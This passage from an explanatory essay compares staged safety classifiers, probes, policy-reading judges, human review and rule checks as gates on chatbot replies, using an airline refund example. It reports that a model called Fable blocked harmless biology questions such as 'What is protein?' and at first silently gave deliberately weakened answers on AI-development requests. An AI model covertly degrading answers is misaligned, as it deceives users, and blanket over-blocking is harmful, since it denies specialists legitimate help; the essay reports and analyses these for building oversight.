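| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and compared with that, the drop is just under a third. The new system reduces computation by a much larger proportion. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

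The month of traffic was a shadow deployment, in which the software records verdicts without acting on them. Even without labels, it shows that false alarms can't have exceeded 0.05% of traffic, because the system flagged no more than that. If the airline's judge flagged 10.8% of replies and only about 1% were failures, at least about 9.8% of all replies would be false alarms.

Flag counts don't show how many failures a filter misses. To estimate that, Anthropic had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Users may adapt to a gate once it is live, so its owners have to repeat such tests.

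Screening could make an LLM judge cheaper too. If an almost free first check sent 5.5% of replies to GPT-5.4 for eight scores each, the cost per million replies would fall from $16,600 to about $900, and only the customers receiving those replies would wait for the judge. But the judge can't catch failures that the first check lets through. If the first check catches 80% of failures and the judge catches 90% of those, together they catch 72%.

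Only a company with access to the chatbot's activations can use a probe. An airline that rents its model from a provider would probably need a small classifier instead, which costs more. In Cunningham and colleagues' third design, the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total cost, even though the large classifier still checked about 10% of traffic. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's were, so combining the probe with the large classifier helped more than combining the two classifiers. The members of Kohli's panels, by contrast, mostly repeated each other's mistakes.

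*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar system from Google DeepMind in which the second stage is a prompted language model. The probe classifies inputs that score above an upper cut-off or below a lower one, and the language model classifies the rest. According to *Exstill* (2026), the system used Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of traffic and outperformed Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Running Flash on 8% of typical traffic would still cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all traffic, so the two figures may come from different settings.

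### False alarms among specialists, and fallback

A classifier with a low average false-alarm rate can still have a high rate for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first classifiers, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and 26% on those from GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Larger classifiers generally had lower rates.

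Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocked almost all biology questions because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" set off the filter. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said safeguards took effect in under 5% of sessions. The effect was much larger for specialists. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions fell from 93% to 56% with the safeguards on.

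Elkan's formula gives such a low cut-off when a missed failure could be catastrophic. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests but gave no recall for either version, so outsiders can't tell how many more harmful requests the new version misses, if any.

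Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive. Most blocked requests go to Claude Opus, a less capable model, instead of ending in a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the app notifies users of the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Users who turn switching off can edit the message or send it to another model themselves. Developers who build on Fable have to set up the fallback, and the response includes a code that identifies the classifier that blocked the request, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

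At first, Fable gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from researchers and developers within hours of the release. Anthropic has since made the downgrade visible for these requests too.

An airline could likewise reduce the cost of a false alarm by showing the customer the official fare rule instead of a blocked reply.

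### Written policies and trained classifiers

Developers usually have to retrain a classifier to change what it blocks. The update to Fable's biology filter took several weeks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a policy and the content as input at run time, and reason about whether the content breaks the policy. If the airline changed a deadline from 90 days to 60, it would only have to edit the policy.

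These models are specialised judges derived from Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained on policy-labelling tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. TechInformed reports that they beat gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model, on OpenAI's internal test of accuracy across several policies. OpenAI was testing its own models, but the result suggests that specialised training can help even when the rules are supplied at run time.

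OpenAI says that a classifier trained for the task may do better on more complex risks. Reading and reasoning also take time. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high to suit the delay they can accept, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computation in some recent launches. That is far above Anthropic's 1%, although the two figures cover different checks.

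OpenAI combines both approaches for topics such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall flag content on these topics, and Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed policy to it. An airline could similarly use a small classifier to flag replies that mention refunds, then send only those replies, with the fare rules, to a slower judge.

### Human review and plain code

Surveys suggest that most teams don't rely on judges alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of surveyed teams used people to check an agent's outputs, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. About 39% combined judges with human checks. All the interviewed teams that used judges also used human review. Their judges scored confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-confidence cases, and the teams checked a random sample of the rest. In some products, the agent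 only suggests an action and a person approves it, which needs no automatic gate but takes staff time.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) also found that teams wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on developers' intuition, user feedback and experts. Wells reports higher use of judges in *The State of AI Evaluations in 2026*, citing Galileo's survey of more than 500 practitioners, in which 67% used them and 93% reported major reliability problems. Galileo sells an alternative to ordinary LLM judges, so it benefits from this result. These percentages cover evaluation in general, including tests before release, so they don't show how many teams let a judge block a live reply.

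Rule-based checks are fast, take little compute, and always give the same verdict on the same input. Dear Algo uses one before it runs a search. It accepts only plans made up of recognised operations and values, and otherwise falls back on another method. This prevents invalid searches, but a valid plan can still fail to match what the user wanted.

The airline could use code to search any reply about bereavement fares for a number of days and block the reply if the number doesn't match the current rule. This check would stop an invented 60-day deadline and use very little compute. It might miss "within two months", and it would pass a reply that gives the right number but wrongly allows applications after travel. A person or a judge given the rule would need to check for those errors.

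### From dangerous content to wrong answers

The low false-alarm rates of safety filters are weak evidence that a judge of correctness could match them. A conversation usually contains enough information for a filter to detect dangerous chemistry, but checking a refund deadline requires a rule that may not be in the conversation. A probe that reads the chatbot's activations would have the same limitation. It may detect that a conversation is about nerve agents, but it can't detect that the airline changed a deadline last week if the chatbot never received the new rule.

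A low false-alarm rate is also easier to reach when screening for weapons requests, because ordinary traffic rarely resembles them. Checking refund replies is harder, because a correct reply and a wrong one may differ by a single number. The 26% false-alarm rate on GPQA chemistry is a better comparison for that task, because those harmless questions resemble forbidden ones.

Even judgements about safety are harder when they depend on what happened in a conversation. The judges that Singh and colleagues tested on voice agents made these judgements badly, although they ran offline with no time limit.

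Shadow deployment, staged checks and fallback are easier to transfer to other applications, because they don't depend on what the evaluator looks for. But each application needs its own measured error rates. Dear Algo is the closest of these systems to a judge of quality. With its false-alarm rate of about 23%, a refund gate would block roughly 2,300 of 9,900 correct replies.
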